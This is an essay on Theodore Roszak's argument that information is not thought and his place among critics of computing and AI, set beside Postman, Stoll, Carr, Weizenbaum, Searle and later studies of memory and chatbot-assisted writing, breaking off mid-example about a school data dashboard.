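# Theodore Roszak's legacy as a precursor of later AI and technology skepticism

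## What Roszak argued about computers, and whether he was against technology

Theodore Roszak (1933–2011) was an American historian and social critic who wrote about youth movements, religion, ecology and, from the early 1980s, computers. He was a carpenter's son and grew up in a working-class Catholic family, according to Partridge's *A Beautiful Politics*. He took a doctorate at Princeton with a dissertation on Thomas Cromwell, and from 1963 until the end of his career he taught at the state college in Hayward, near San Francisco. Richardson and Kramer (2025), in *The Social Critic Who Predicted Big Tech’s Dark Turn*, credit him with coining the word "counterculture" for the youth revolt of the 1960s, but Partridge says only that he popularised it. Roszak, who acknowledged that he had no training in engineering, wrote about what people believed about computers and who encouraged those beliefs.

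The background to that interest is technocracy, his name for a society run by corporate and technical experts in pursuit of efficiency and control. In *The Making of a Counter Culture*, Roszak (1969) wrote that those who govern such a society justify their power by appealing to technical experts, who in turn appeal to science, above which there is no higher authority. He thought capitalist and communist states alike were heading this way, and that party quarrels left the technocracy untouched because every party took efficiency for granted. He compared it to an umpire who sets the limits of the game but whom the spectators forget. He argued that citizens defer to experts when systems become too large and intricate to follow, and that they eventually do so on sex, child-rearing and leisure as well. He carried into his writing on computers the suspicion that people who claim expertise may also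 be claiming power.

By the mid-1980s, some people who had been part of the counterculture in 1969 were selling computers. Roszak lectured on the connection in San Francisco in April 1985, published the lecture as a small book the next year, and later put it online. The online version, *From Satori to Silicon Valley* (Roszak, 2000), changed little except the style and added new sections at the end. He divided the counterculture into "reversionaries", who wanted to go back to nature and small communities, and "technophiles", who expected advanced technology to take them to much the same place. Many people wanted both the return to nature and the technology. In 1971 a group of Berkeley programmers, angry that governments and corporations had almost exclusive use of computers, got a retired time-sharing machine so that activists could compile mailing lists and run voter surveys. Their project,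 Resource One, became Community Memory, which aimed to put free public terminals in places such as a branch library and a record shop.

Roszak admired the hobbyists' idealism but thought it naive. He argued that rich institutions could outspend and outwait them, and that corporations and security agencies would use the technology for surveillance long before the personal computer could restore democracy. He also doubted the aim itself, remarking that the Berkeley programmers wanted to open up access to information "as if information were what radical social change most requires".

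That aside grew into *The Cult of Information*, which Pantheon published in 1986 with the subtitle *The Folklore of Computers and the True Art of Thinking*. A revised edition came out in 1994 with a long new introduction. Its new subtitle included the phrase "A Neo-Luddite Treatise" and replaced the folklore of computers with high tech and artificial intelligence. By "folklore" Roszak meant the promises, predictions and science fiction that surround the computer, such as the idea that it is an evolving organism or may be smarter than people. In *The Computer Trap*, an interview from about 1987, he told Drake that the public image of computers mattered as much as the reality.

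### Ideas before information

The central argument goes in four steps:

1. Minds think with ideas. They use information, but they do not think with it.
2. Ideas come before information, because an idea decides which facts are worth having.
3. Computers process information and do nothing else.
4. So more processing is not more thought, and the computer is a poor model of the mind.

Roszak uses "information" in its everyday sense, to mean separate facts that each answer a specific question. His examples in the interview with Drake were a telephone number and the cheapest flight from Toronto to New Orleans, and he was glad to leave both to a machine. He ranks knowledge above information. Scattered experimental results are information, while the theory that orders them is knowledge, and it takes ideas to order them. Roszak states this second premise in *Of Ideas and Data*, the chapter that makes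 the argument: "Ideas come first because ideas define, contain, and eventually produce information."

His favourite example is the conviction that all men are created equal, which he called a master idea and held to owe nothing to research. People come out unequal on any measure, whether height, strength or examination marks, but believers in equality don't give up the idea when they see the results, because it concerns what people are owed. The idea also leads people to collect new information. A government that believes in equality has a reason to count how many women can vote or what different races earn, while one that believes in a natural order of ranks does not. Roszak concluded that schools should teach children to compare and criticise ideas by reading, writing and speaking, and that hands-on computing could wait until high school or college. He thought that raising young children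 on data would harm them, and he called the adult version of the problem "data glut", meaning so much information that it hinders judgment.

In April 1986, Kirkus Reviews disputed the strongest form of Roszak's claim, that master ideas are based on no information whatsoever, using two of his own examples. The reviewer objected that "Man is a rational animal" comes from the ancient philosopher Porphyry, who drew it from what he observed, and that "Jesus died for our sins" is based on information in a scriptural text.

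The reviewer is right to reject the phrase "no information whatsoever." Nobody would have called humans rational without seeing some of them reason, and the Christian claim presupposes that a particular man died. Master ideas therefore rest on some information, and a false report could discredit a few of them. But observation alone could not have supplied the definition of humans as rational. People also sleep, quarrel and laugh, and whoever singles out reason as the thing that makes them human has decided what matters. Similarly, a reader who learns from the text that the death was "for our sins" has found an idea that an earlier writer had already formed. Roszak can still defend the more modest thesis that facts do not add up to such an idea until somebody interprets them, and his argument needs no more than that. The same review accused him of treating data and ideas as opposed. That seems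 unfair, because the book allows that information can help to call an idea into question, provided that a rival idea guides its use.

The third premise is shakier. Someone who thinks that reasoning is very elaborate processing can accept the first two and add that ideas are themselves patterns, which a machine might hold and manipulate as a brain does. To rule this out, Roszak had to show that ideas cannot be built up out of processing. According to Publishers Weekly's favourable review, *Cult of Information* (1986), his answer was that ideas have living meanings and produce convictions, and that machines will never have either, but this restates his conclusion. In the interview with Drake, he argued instead that artificial intelligence researchers had promised a machine equal to the mind for some thirty years, had not delivered it, and never would. That record justifies distrust of the next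 deadline, but it is a poor reason to call the project hopeless. Roszak partly recognised this, since he called the hypothesis behind the field as sensible as anything in Plato or Descartes and reserved his anger for people who presented it as proven fact and promised results in three to five years.

Roszak made a more durable argument later in the same interview, when Drake asked how machines of such limited use could threaten anyone. He answered that people might cut a task down until a computer could do it, then declare the result adequate. He thought this had already happened in finance, where rigid trading programs acted on figures and ignored the state of the economy. Medicine might follow with automated diagnosis, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned missile shield, would leave judgments about war and survival to software. This argument doesn't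 depend on what machines can do in principle, but it does need evidence in each case that the reduced task leaves out something important, and for medicine Roszak had only a prediction.

### Shannon's measure

How did so humble a thing as information come to stand for the whole work of the mind? Roszak's explanation involves an engineer's redefinition of the word. In the 1940s Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wanted a measure of the load that messages place on a telephone line. His measure ignores what a message means and whether it is true, and counts only how much uncertainty the message removes. If a source sends messages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message is

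H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with a probability of ½ each, so the formula gives ½ + ½ = 1 bit per toss. A coin with two heads gives zero, because the toss tells nobody anything.

By Shannon's measure, 25 random keystrokes carry more than twice as much information as the master idea "All men are created equal," which is also 25 characters long. On a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, each random keystroke carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, so the whole string carries about 119 bits. The sentence carries less because English is so regular that a reader can often guess the next letter. Even at a generous two bits per character, it carries only 50 bits.

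Roszak understood this. "Even gibberish might be 'information' if somebody cared to transmit it", he wrote. *what is information*, by mcrawford, quotes the line to mark the break with ordinary usage. Roszak also claimed that the prestige of the technical word rubbed off on the everyday one, so that the public came to treat information processing as the essence of thought. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, did not believe this. In unfinished notes for a review of the book, drafted in April and May 1986, he called the account of Shannon a "fantasy" but gave no reason. He was more likely objecting to the history Roszak built on Shannon's measure than to Roszak's definition of it, which was correct.

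Some evidence favours Roszak. Kirkus Reviews quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on people and machines as "precisely parallel" in their efforts to control entropy through feedback, which applies engineering vocabulary to people. But Wiener was comparing systems of control, which does not require confusing bits with knowledge. The salesmen of the 1980s did not rely on Shannon's technical sense of "information" either. When they promised families access to information, they meant facts and databases, and they wrongly assumed that facts were what people mostly lacked. The phrase "information processing" is stronger evidence, because it means handling symbols whatever they stand for when applied to a computer, but suggests understanding them when applied to a person. Anyone who argues from the phrase that the two activities are the same has confused the two senses of the word,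 as Roszak described. A definition cannot settle how many enthusiasts in the 1970s and 1980s argued this way rather than using the phrase loosely. Roszak's main argument does not depend on the answer, because its premises use only the everyday sense of "information".

### A cult, or advertising?

In his drafts, McCarthy described himself as a "rabid" enthusiast for technological progress but found some of the complaints justified. He agreed that there was much exaggeration in the talk about personal computers, computer literacy and the information society. He would not call it a cult, though, because it had no organisation and no leader. He saw a collection of fads and the usual work of advertisers, helped by enthusiasts, and he added that the hucksters were running around in circles like everyone else.

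Roszak used the word "cult" to describe an attitude, which people can hold without a leader. Kairos' *The Cult of Information*, a review of the second edition, quotes the preface, where he likens the words "information" and "Information Age" to relics of the True Cross, "emblems of salvation". The commercial half of his case describes ordinary marketing and doesn't require a plot. He told Drake that computer makers gave universities free equipment and signed professors up to joint development contracts, which made it less likely that anyone on campus would criticise the product. McCarthy's concession about advertisers covers most of this.

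Roszak sometimes wrote as if someone were deliberately causing the glut of information. Steinberg's *Sammelrezension* (1987), a German review of the first edition, reports Roszak's charge that governments now deceive the public by giving it more information than it can digest. McCarthy wondered how even a president and Congress acting together would increase or reduce the flow of information. His question is fair, but an unplanned glut would do the same damage to judgment.

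### The neutral tool

David Thornburg, an editor at the home-computing magazine *Compute!*, shared Roszak's distaste for talk of computer consciousness but disliked the book. In *Speak Softly And Carry A Big RAM*, he complained that Roszak attacked an entire field for the excesses of a few and forgot that technology is "inherently neutral". He said people had put computers to bad uses, just as they had fountain pens.

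The complaint about a few fanatics is partly right. Roszak told Drake that artificial intelligence was close to being "utterly fraudulent", but his own remark about Plato and Descartes does not support such a sweeping verdict on the discipline. Still, some of the large claims came from mainstream figures. Richard Cyert, the president of Carnegie-Mellon University, had said that the great university of the future would be the one with a great computer system. McCarthy copied the sentence into his notes and answered "Maybe so", but not with the facilities Cyert had described.

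Thornburg's hobby provides a better objection. He had spent years using Logo, a programming language popular in schools, to draw the patterns of ferns and of cracks in drying mud. The computer made it so easy to test a hypothesis that he asked questions he would not otherwise have dared to ask. Roszak could reply that the questions were still Thornburg's, which is true, but saying only that ideas come first leaves out the computer's effect on which questions he was willing to ask.

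Roszak addressed the neutrality of technology in general terms in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, his 1997 foreword to a collection of writings against modern technology. He credited the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, with being the first to make it clear that technology is not neutral. He argued that whoever owns machines has power over those who do not, and that an invention that is harmless on a small scale can become destructive when profit drives it to a large one. This is a weaker claim than that of the media critic Neil Postman, who held that the form of a technology largely determines its uses. It still undermines the comparison with fountain pens, since a pen does what its holder wants, while a bank's trading system does what the bank wants. But Roszak never denied that the same kind of machine can serve good or bad ends, and his hopes for computers in libraries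 assume that it can.

### The neo-Luddite label

Those hopes are the best evidence against the charge that he was simply hostile to technology. In the first edition, Roszak already argued that if computerised information services have a natural home, it is the public library. Steinberg repeats his complaint that American industry had given countless computers to schools and not one to a library. In the revised edition of 1994, Roszak extended this hope to the internet. According to the University of California Press, he looked to libraries and free public access to the network to make computing a democratic force. In the preface he rejects "doctrinaire technophobia" and expresses a "healthy respect" for the computer, which Kairos reports him calling "a valuable public servant". He wrote the book on a word processor. When his German publisher retitled it *Der Verlust des Denkens* ("The Loss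 of Thinking"), Steinberg protested that the title aimed the book at gloomy readers who blame every misfortune on a screen, with whom Roszak had nothing in common.

Kirkus Reviews asked why Roszak, who knew that his own word processor was only a drudge, feared that other people could not work this out for themselves. The same review mentions that many colleges by then required their students to buy a computer. Even students who understood the machine perfectly well would have had to pay for one.

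Roszak called himself a neo-Luddite, and in the 1985 lecture he joked about his "usual Luddite instincts". A religious group had invited him to a "planetary symposium" on simple living, to be held in three cities linked by satellite, with giant video screens in each, and he suggested that the means might conflict with the end. The cost of the equipment bankrupted the organisers. The 1997 foreword explains his position more carefully. It describes the original Luddites as weavers who had lost their work to power looms, petitioned the owners and then Parliament, and broke machines only after both had ignored them. Roszak thought they would have settled for a living wage and some job security. He wanted modern Luddites to "scale down, slow down, decentralize, democratize", and he placed himself in the "conflicted middle" of the movement, among people who fly to conferences against technology.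 Surgery had saved his life and medicines kept him breathing. He loved films and admired the ingenuity of his word processor, but he feared that dependence on computers would end in disaster.

So Roszak was not against technology, though he chose a label that invited people to think he was. The accusation is still partly fair. In 1969 he went beyond machinery to attack the belief that science is the only reliable way to gain knowledge, and Partridge notes that one critic, Andrew Greeley, accused him of preaching a new irrationality. His objection to large-scale technology also applies to computers. In the 1985 lecture he suspected an "insurmountable hostility" between the large-scale technology on which the computer industry depends and the values that the counterculture had hoped to save. Public library terminals depend on that industry too, so it is hard to see how libraries avoid this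 conflict. By 2000 Roszak was gloomier still. He wrote that the corporations that had "picked up all the marbles" were those for which the computer was simply a commodity.

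## Postman, Stoll and Carr compared with Roszak

Neil Postman, Clifford Stoll and Nicholas Carr all argued, as Roszak had, that enthusiasts were overselling computers. This does not prove that they got the argument from him, but Postman did know Roszak's work. He praised *The Cult of Information* in 1994 and quoted Roszak in 1995.

### Postman and the failure of filters

In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) sorts cultures into three kinds by how their tools relate to their beliefs. In a tool-using culture, beliefs govern how tools are used. Pope Innocent II forbade the use of the crossbow against Christians, and a code of honour governed when a samurai could draw each of his two swords. Postman thought all cultures were of this kind until the seventeenth century. In a technocracy, tools compete with religion, custom and politics for authority, but the older beliefs survive, as they did in nineteenth-century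 America. In a technopoly, the culture takes its authority, satisfactions and orders from technology. The alternatives become invisible without being banned, because words such as "truth", "privacy" and "intelligence" change their meaning to fit the machines. He thought the United States was the only technopoly so far.

Postman's "technocracy" is therefore milder than Roszak's. The society Roszak described in 1969, where people defer to experts even on child-rearing, is closer to a technopoly. Postman includes rule by experts among technopoly's assumptions, along with the belief that whatever nobody can measure either does not exist or has no value. According to Postman, Frederick Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) first set out these assumptions. Taylor's system replaced the judgment of factory workers with rules drawn from the study of their movements.

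Postman argues that a surplus of information pushes a culture into technopoly. He compares social institutions to an immune system, because they keep out unwanted information as it destroys unwanted cells. A court excludes hearsay and keeps a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury. A university leaves astrology and creationism out of its catalogue. Families keep some subjects from children, while churches and political parties tell their followers which claims deserve attention. Each institution relies on a theory of what matters, and Postman admits that all such theories oversimplify. He gives the example of the Democrats he grew up among, who regarded anything a Republican told them as rubbish.

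These filters fail in stages. Technology increases the supply of information until the institutions struggle to cope. People add new controls, but technical controls produce still more information. Eventually nobody can tell which facts are relevant to their lives. Postman (1990) had already described this breakdown in *Informing Ourselves to Death*, a speech to German computer scientists that IBM's German branch sponsored. As evidence he gave a list that he reused for years, which included 260,000 American billboards and 60 billion pieces of junk mail a year.

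Roszak's account of the data glut is much the same as Postman's, since in both, people need some prior conviction to decide which facts to keep. But Roszak looked for that conviction in the ideas people hold, and Postman in the institutions that sustain them. Postman's version better explains why a glut might get worse even among people who read and argue well. His filters, though, can keep out truths as easily as nonsense. By Postman's own account, the cardinal who opposed Galileo was defending a filter, and so was William Jennings Bryan when he argued against evolution in a Tennessee courtroom in 1925. Postman disowns fundamentalism but offers no general rule for telling a good filter from a bad one. Roszak has the same difficulty with master ideas, since belief in a natural hierarchy can organise facts just as belief in human equality can.

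Postman often said that inadequate information does not cause nuclear war, famine or crime. This is doubtful for famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that famines do not happen in democracies with a free press, partly because reporters warn the government early. But his argument also requires a government that has to answer to voters, so a warning alone would not be enough.

Postman and Roszak hold very similar views of the data-processing model of the mind. Postman calls it a metaphor "gone mad", in which people first say that humans resemble machines in some respects, then that they are little else but machines, and finally treat machines as human. McCarthy held that even a thermostat has beliefs, and when the philosopher John Searle asked which ones, he listed three: it is too hot in here, too cold, or just right. Postman objects that this redefines a belief as something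 a thing does and leaves out any inner state. His objection describes McCarthy's position fairly but does not show that it is wrong. Postman gives little argument for his own view that meaning is rooted in biology and includes feelings that no symbol can capture, so his case against a thinking machine is no stronger than Roszak's. He is also careless about computing, writing that Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA imitated a therapist, had "in effect, created a Turing machine". A Turing machine is an abstract model of computation, and Postman evidently meant a machine that could pass for a person in conversation.

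Postman is more persuasive about responsibility. Borrowing a term from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, he describes an "agentic shift", in which people transfer responsibility for an outcome to something more abstract than themselves. A bank teller who cannot give a customer's balance says the computers are down, as if nobody at the bank were responsible. Postman, who ran a university department, admits that when pressed he had occasionally justified a decision by what "the computer shows", and that nobody ever challenged him. Like Roszak's warning about people who simplify a task until a computer can do it, this argument holds whether or not machines can think.

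The two men differed over the Luddite label. In *Of Luddites, Learning, and Life*, Postman (1993) defended the machine-breakers as people protecting their children from the factories, but denied that he was one of them. He said he was indifferent to computers in schools because the serious problems there were social and moral. He judged any new device by asking what problem it solved. A car salesman told him that cruise control solved the problem of keeping his foot on the gas, which had never bothered him in 35 years of driving. He bought the car anyway, because cruise control was standard on that model, and concluded that new technologies tend to reduce people's choices.

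The evidence of Roszak's influence on Postman begins in 1994. The bibliography and index of *Technopoly* include Weizenbaum but not Roszak, and the 1993 essay does not mention Roszak either. In 1994, Postman endorsed the revised *Cult of Information*. The University of California Press quotes him calling it "nothing short of a basic book" on the ecology of technology. According to seminar notes from Brown University, he quoted Roszak on page 44 of *The End of Education* (1995). The quotation is about people who have no clear idea what they mean by information or why they should want so much of it.

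By then Postman had been making his own case for years. *Book Review- The End of Education* quotes a passage he published in 1979, in which people who lose confidence in their ability to think and judge hand those functions over to machines. In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), he complained that the telegraph flooded people with facts they could not act on. Both books came out before *The Cult of Information*, so Postman cannot have taken these ideas from it. A common source is more likely. Roszak discussed the French sociologist Jacques Ellul's *The Technological Society* in his 1969 book, and *Technopoly* lists it too. Postman's only documented debts to Roszak are an endorsement and a quotation.

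### Stoll's forecasts

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer in Berkeley who had been online since 1971. He became famous for tracking down German hackers who were stealing American military secrets, a story he told in *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). When he turned against the internet in *Silicon Snake Oil* (1995), many computer enthusiasts regarded him as a traitor. In an interview with Chidley (1995) in *Reality Check*, he listed three false promises of the internet: close relationships, cheap and good information, and useful life skills. He thought there was a little truth in each. Still, he said he could live quite well for a month without his computer but not for two days without a plumber, so schools might do better to teach basic crafts than computer literacy.

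Much of Stoll's criticism is close to Roszak's. Stoll complained that the internet offered a lot of ore and few nuggets, and he feared that trivia would bury important literature without anyone banning it. Both men also objected to computers in schools. In remarks from 1995, collected in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*, Stoll observed that schools were putting computer labs where the music and art rooms used to be. Roszak was still arguing about computers in classrooms two years later in *Class Wars* (Papert and Roszak, 1997), a debate with Seymour Papert, one of the creators of Logo, published in the *Wall Street Journal*'s interactive edition.

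Roszak hoped that libraries would make computing democratic, whereas Stoll expected computers to use up the book budget and leave "a library without value". Their reasons for doubt also differed. Unlike Roszak, Stoll had little to say about what thinking is. He compared the promises made for the network with what he found when he turned on his modem, and he missed the company of his family and neighbours while he was online.

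Edge's *The Skeptic*, a profile of Stoll, quotes him as saying "this cult of computing gives me the heebie-jeebies". He meant the pressure to have an e-mail address and a home page so as not to be left behind. The phrase sounds like Roszak, but "cult" is a common enough insult that the two could have chosen it independently. Neither the profile nor the interview with Chidley mentions Roszak, so they offer no evidence that he influenced Stoll.

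Reviewers accused Stoll of choosing easy opponents. McGreal (1995), in *A Snake, Some Oil*, wondered whether anyone believed that the net would cure everything. He likened the book to Soviet reporting on the West, in which every item was true but negative. McGreal ran a distance-education network in Canada and so had a stake in the dispute, but he found a real flaw in Stoll's argument, which compared online lessons with an inspiring teacher in the room. McGreal suggested comparing twenty students who had a good teacher online with 1,500 in a windowless hall listening to a dull lecturer read from twenty-year-old notes.

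Rheingold (1995), in *Technology criticism, ethics and you*, agreed that some people ought to turn off their computers, but thought they were only a small proportion of those online. He called the internet a lifeline for people caring for relatives with AIDS or Alzheimer's disease, and for disabled or frightened people who rarely went out after dark. This answers Stoll's complaint about lost human contact, because these people often had no one else to talk to, but it does not address his complaint about inflated promises, which both reviewers partly shared.

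Stoll's forecasts have damaged his reputation more than the reviews did. He declared that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, but many people now read the news only on a screen. He also declared that libraries' books would never all be digitised and available by computer. Not every book is online, but scanning projects have digitised tens of millions. He doubted that corner video shops would disappear or that his telephone would merge with his computer. Streaming has since closed almost all the shops, and smartphones have combined the two devices. His worst mistake was to think that obscurity would protect privacy, because databases had such odd structures that nobody would bother to match them. Data brokers have since built an industry on matching them. Roszak judged this much better, since he expected corporations and security agencies to use computers for surveillance.

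Some of what Stoll wrote still holds true. He warned of online fraud, and he doubted that more bandwidth would end congestion, since people would send larger files. But readers remember his mistakes. In 2010, after the website Boing Boing drew attention to his 1995 *Newsweek* article, Stoll replied in the comments that he had been wrong. He explained that he had been trying to counter the many predictions that the internet would solve everyone's problems.

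In a comment printed with the Edge profile, Bill Gates welcomed Stoll as a devil's advocate but already thought he underestimated how quickly the industry would remove the limitations he criticised. An objection that something is slow, expensive or hard to use holds only until somebody improves it. Forecasts can also be checked against events, and anyone with a smartphone can see that Stoll was wrong about the telephone. No product launch could refute Roszak's claim that information is not thought, because that claim concerns what the words mean and how facts acquire their importance. Roszak's argument has therefore aged better than Stoll's, but partly because a conceptual argument can be wrong for decades without any event exposing the mistake.

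### Carr and the experiments

Rheingold finished his review still waiting for someone to get "the big picture" on how machines were reshaping minds. The technology writer Nicholas Carr attempted it in "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", a 2008 essay in *The Atlantic*. Carr had noticed that his concentration drifted after two or three pages of a book, and friends told him the same about themselves. He admitted that such anecdotes proved little and that the long-term experiments were still to come. As interim evidence, he cited researchers at University College London who had examined the computer logs of two research sites and found visitors skimming a page or two before moving on.

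"Is Google Making Us Stupid?" has much in common with the work of both Roszak and Postman. Carr objects to what he sees as Google's belief that the mind is an outdated computer in need of a faster processor. Like Postman, he discusses Taylor's work in factories and Plato's story of a king who feared that writing would weaken memory. He quotes Weizenbaum but does not mention Roszak, so the essay is evidence only that their arguments are similar, not that Roszak influenced him.

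In *The Shallows* (2010), Carr argued that reading on the web overloads working memory, which can hold only the few items a person is attending to. Learning requires moving those items into long-term memory and connecting them with what is already there. A book lets readers take in material at a steady pace that they control. A web page adds links, each of which requires a small decision, and alerts that interrupt, so less of what people read becomes lasting knowledge. Carr also argued that because the brain adapts to whatever it does often, people who skim all day get better at skimming and worse at sustained reading.

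Roszak was happy to leave facts such as telephone numbers to a machine, whereas Carr thought people build understanding from what they remember, and warned against handing memory over to machines. The disagreement is smaller for telephone numbers than for history or chemistry, where it is hard to see how anyone could compare ideas without remembering a fair number of facts. Carr seems to be right, and Roszak separated information from thought too sharply.

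The psychologist Steven Pinker disputed Carr's larger claim in *The New York Times* in 2010. He argued that experience does not remake the brain's basic capacities, and that if electronic media were ruining intelligence, the quality of science would be falling. But scientists are unusually disciplined, so their success is weak evidence of whether other people read less carefully than they used to.

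Carr turned from the individual to society in *Superbloom* (2025). The title refers to a spectacular poppy bloom in California in 2019, which attracted crowds who wanted to photograph themselves for social media and who then became targets of anger online. Carr attacks the old hope that more communication will bring more understanding. He argues that people who learn more about one another often find more to dislike, and that easy, constant messaging leaves them little time to reflect. Roszak had similarly criticized the hope that more information would bring more thought.

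Roszak asked what thinking is, while Carr asks what media do to attention and memory, a question psychologists can test. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011) ran four experiments for *Google Effects on Memory*. In the first, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours in which words appeared on a screen. People are slower to name the colour of a word that is already on their minds. After hard questions, participants averaged 712 milliseconds for words connected with computers and 591 for unrelated words, which suggested that not knowing an answer made them think of looking it up.

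The other experiments tested memory. In one, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another, the computer saved each statement in a folder with a dull name such as "facts" or "data". Participants recalled the right folder 49 per cent of the time, but only 23 per cent of the statements. The researchers compared this to the way couples and colleagues remember who knows what and rely on each other's knowledge. On that reading, people were dividing up the work sensibly, and their memories had not decayed.

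In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues published repeats of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen gave a clear result in the original direction. The colour-naming experiment was among the eight that did not, even with a larger sample. The team did not repeat the experiments on saved and erased statements, where the evidence is better but depends on conditions. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the saving process. These experiments all measured what people remember within a short laboratory session, so they can neither confirm nor refute Carr's claim about years of habit.

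Chatbots raised the question again because they can supply arguments as well as facts. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote short essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no help. Over three sessions, the measured coordination between brain regions was strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

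Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without it and the unaided writers could use it. The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than the unaided group had reached by its third session. Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that relying on the tool had left a "cognitive debt". But lack of practice could explain the difference, since the unaided group had already written without help three times and the others were doing so for the first time. The comparison also rests on only nine people. The results from the first three sessions are firmer but still hard to interpret, since weaker connectivity may mean only that the task was easier, and people naturally remember less of a text they did not write.

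The essays bear more directly on Roszak's argument than the brain recordings do. Those written with ChatGPT were more alike than those written without help, and the English teachers who marked the essays described some as "soulless", with nearly perfect language but little personal insight. The teachers were judging whether the writer had an idea, which Roszak thought had to come first.

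## Roszak among humanistic critics of AI and datafication

MIT Technology Review's *Information* (1999) paired Roszak with the philosopher Albert Borgmann as critics sounding a "humanist alarm" about computers. The reviewer replied to both that the only way to deal with a glut of information is more information, such as a book review that tells people what to skip. This reply concedes a good deal to Roszak, because a review helps only if the reviewer has judged what is worth reading.

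Humanistic critics of AI argue from human meaning, judgment and purpose more than from engineering limits. People often conflate their arguments, but only some of those arguments depend on the machine performing badly.

### Four arguments and a capable machine

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and being in a situation, and that rules cannot capture it. A rule applies only in the right circumstances, so a machine needs another rule to recognise them, and then another to apply that one. People avoid this regress because they are already engaged in an activity and can see what matters to it. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel provided a standard example of the difficulty: in "the box was in the pen", English speakers know that the pen is a child's playpen because they know a box is too big to fit inside a writing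 pen.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now handle that sentence easily without a body. They learn from enormous amounts of text, so Dreyfus seems to have been right that hand-written rules would fail but wrong that language requires a body. Evgeny Morozov wrote in Boston Review (2024) that the position of the "AI futilitarians", who enjoyed explaining why AI would never succeed, was "in crisis". He noted that the new systems work on very different principles from those the philosophers had attacked. Dreyfus could still make the much smaller claim that physical skills need a body.

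Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible, but argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not let computers make some decisions. His secretary knew that ELIZA was a simple program, yet she asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He was appalled when psychiatrists proposed automating therapy. McCarthy had once asked him what judges know that nobody can tell a computer, and had answered his own question with "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point, because a judge has to draw on human experience to understand a defendant, and a computer does not share that experience.

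Weizenbaum's conclusion can stand however well the machine performs, but if a program sentenced people more fairly than judges do, keeping the judges would send some people to prison unjustly. His defenders would have to explain why having a human judge justifies that. He also had a weaker argument, that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, which would fail if somebody learned how. Berry (2025) argues in *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* that Weizenbaum's distinction between a computer's decision and a person's choice collapses once digital systems shape the culture in which people choose. That may make the distinction harder to apply, but it does not show that Weizenbaum was wrong to draw it.

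In 1980 John Searle imagined himself in a room, following an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, and concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word, though critics doubt that his failure to understand Chinese shows that the whole system fails too.

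Searle's argument does not imply that machines will fail at any task, so no success by a machine could refute it. A school that wanted to replace its teachers with software could accept everything he wrote. But Searle does offer a reason, which Roszak lacked, for thinking that processing cannot add up to meaning.

Roszak held that ideas precede data and that computers only process data. Suppose a program reads thousands of experimental results and proposes a theory that orders them, and the theory proves correct. On Roszak's account, ordering scattered results takes an idea, so the program either had one or borrowed one from the people whose writing it learned from. There is some truth in the second answer, but human scientists borrow ideas too. Such a program would therefore undermine his belief that only people supply ideas, though ideas could still come before data.

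His other claim, that powerful interests gain when people forget where data come from, would hold in either case. A company with a very good machine still decides what the machine is for, and profits if customers treat its output as fact.

Weizenbaum was the closest of the three to Roszak. In a 1976 review, McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum's book supported the same view of science as Roszak, Jacques Ellul and the historian Lewis Mumford. Weizenbaum later endorsed the 1994 edition of *The Cult of Information*. The University of California Press quotes him calling it "thoughtful, sensitive, and sane" and the herald of a new evaluation of science and technology. Although he admired the book, his own had come out ten years before its first edition.

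### A pupil on a dashboard

Datafication means turning activities and people into data that others can count, trade and act on. The media scholar José van Dijck examined the beliefs behind it, which she calls "dataism", in *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance* (2014). Dataism is trust both in data as a neutral picture of people and in the companies, governments and researchers who handle the data. She describes it as a "widespread secular belief", which is close to what Roszak meant by a cult.

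One of van Dijck's examples could have come from Roszak. Researchers followed people who had searched for "home mortgage" online. Six weeks later these people were searching for insurance and taxes, after three months for furnishings, and after six months for pools and patio accessories. Van Dijck points out that this pattern, which seems to emerge from the data by itself, answers an unstated question about what new homeowners might buy. The idea came before the pattern, and it was an advertiser's idea. Van Dijck does not cite Roszak, so she probably reached the point independently.

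A hypothetical example shows how far Roszak's argument reaches. A teacher opens the dashboard of a school's learning platform, which gives one pupil a reading score of 62, an amber light for "engagement" and a 70 per cent risk of failing the year.

Roszak's argument applies well to reading scores. To produce a score, somebody has to decide what counts as reading, perhaps choosing the right answer out of four. The score doesn't measure whether a student argues with the book or goes back to it for pleasure, and the software company benefits if the school forgets this. In the 1994 preface, which Kairos quotes, Roszak feared that schools would dilute reason and imagination with "low grade mechanical counterfeits". Pérez-Urbina (2025) makes a similar complaint in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* about people who reduce learning to a measurable output and then expect laptops or AI tutors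 to improve it.

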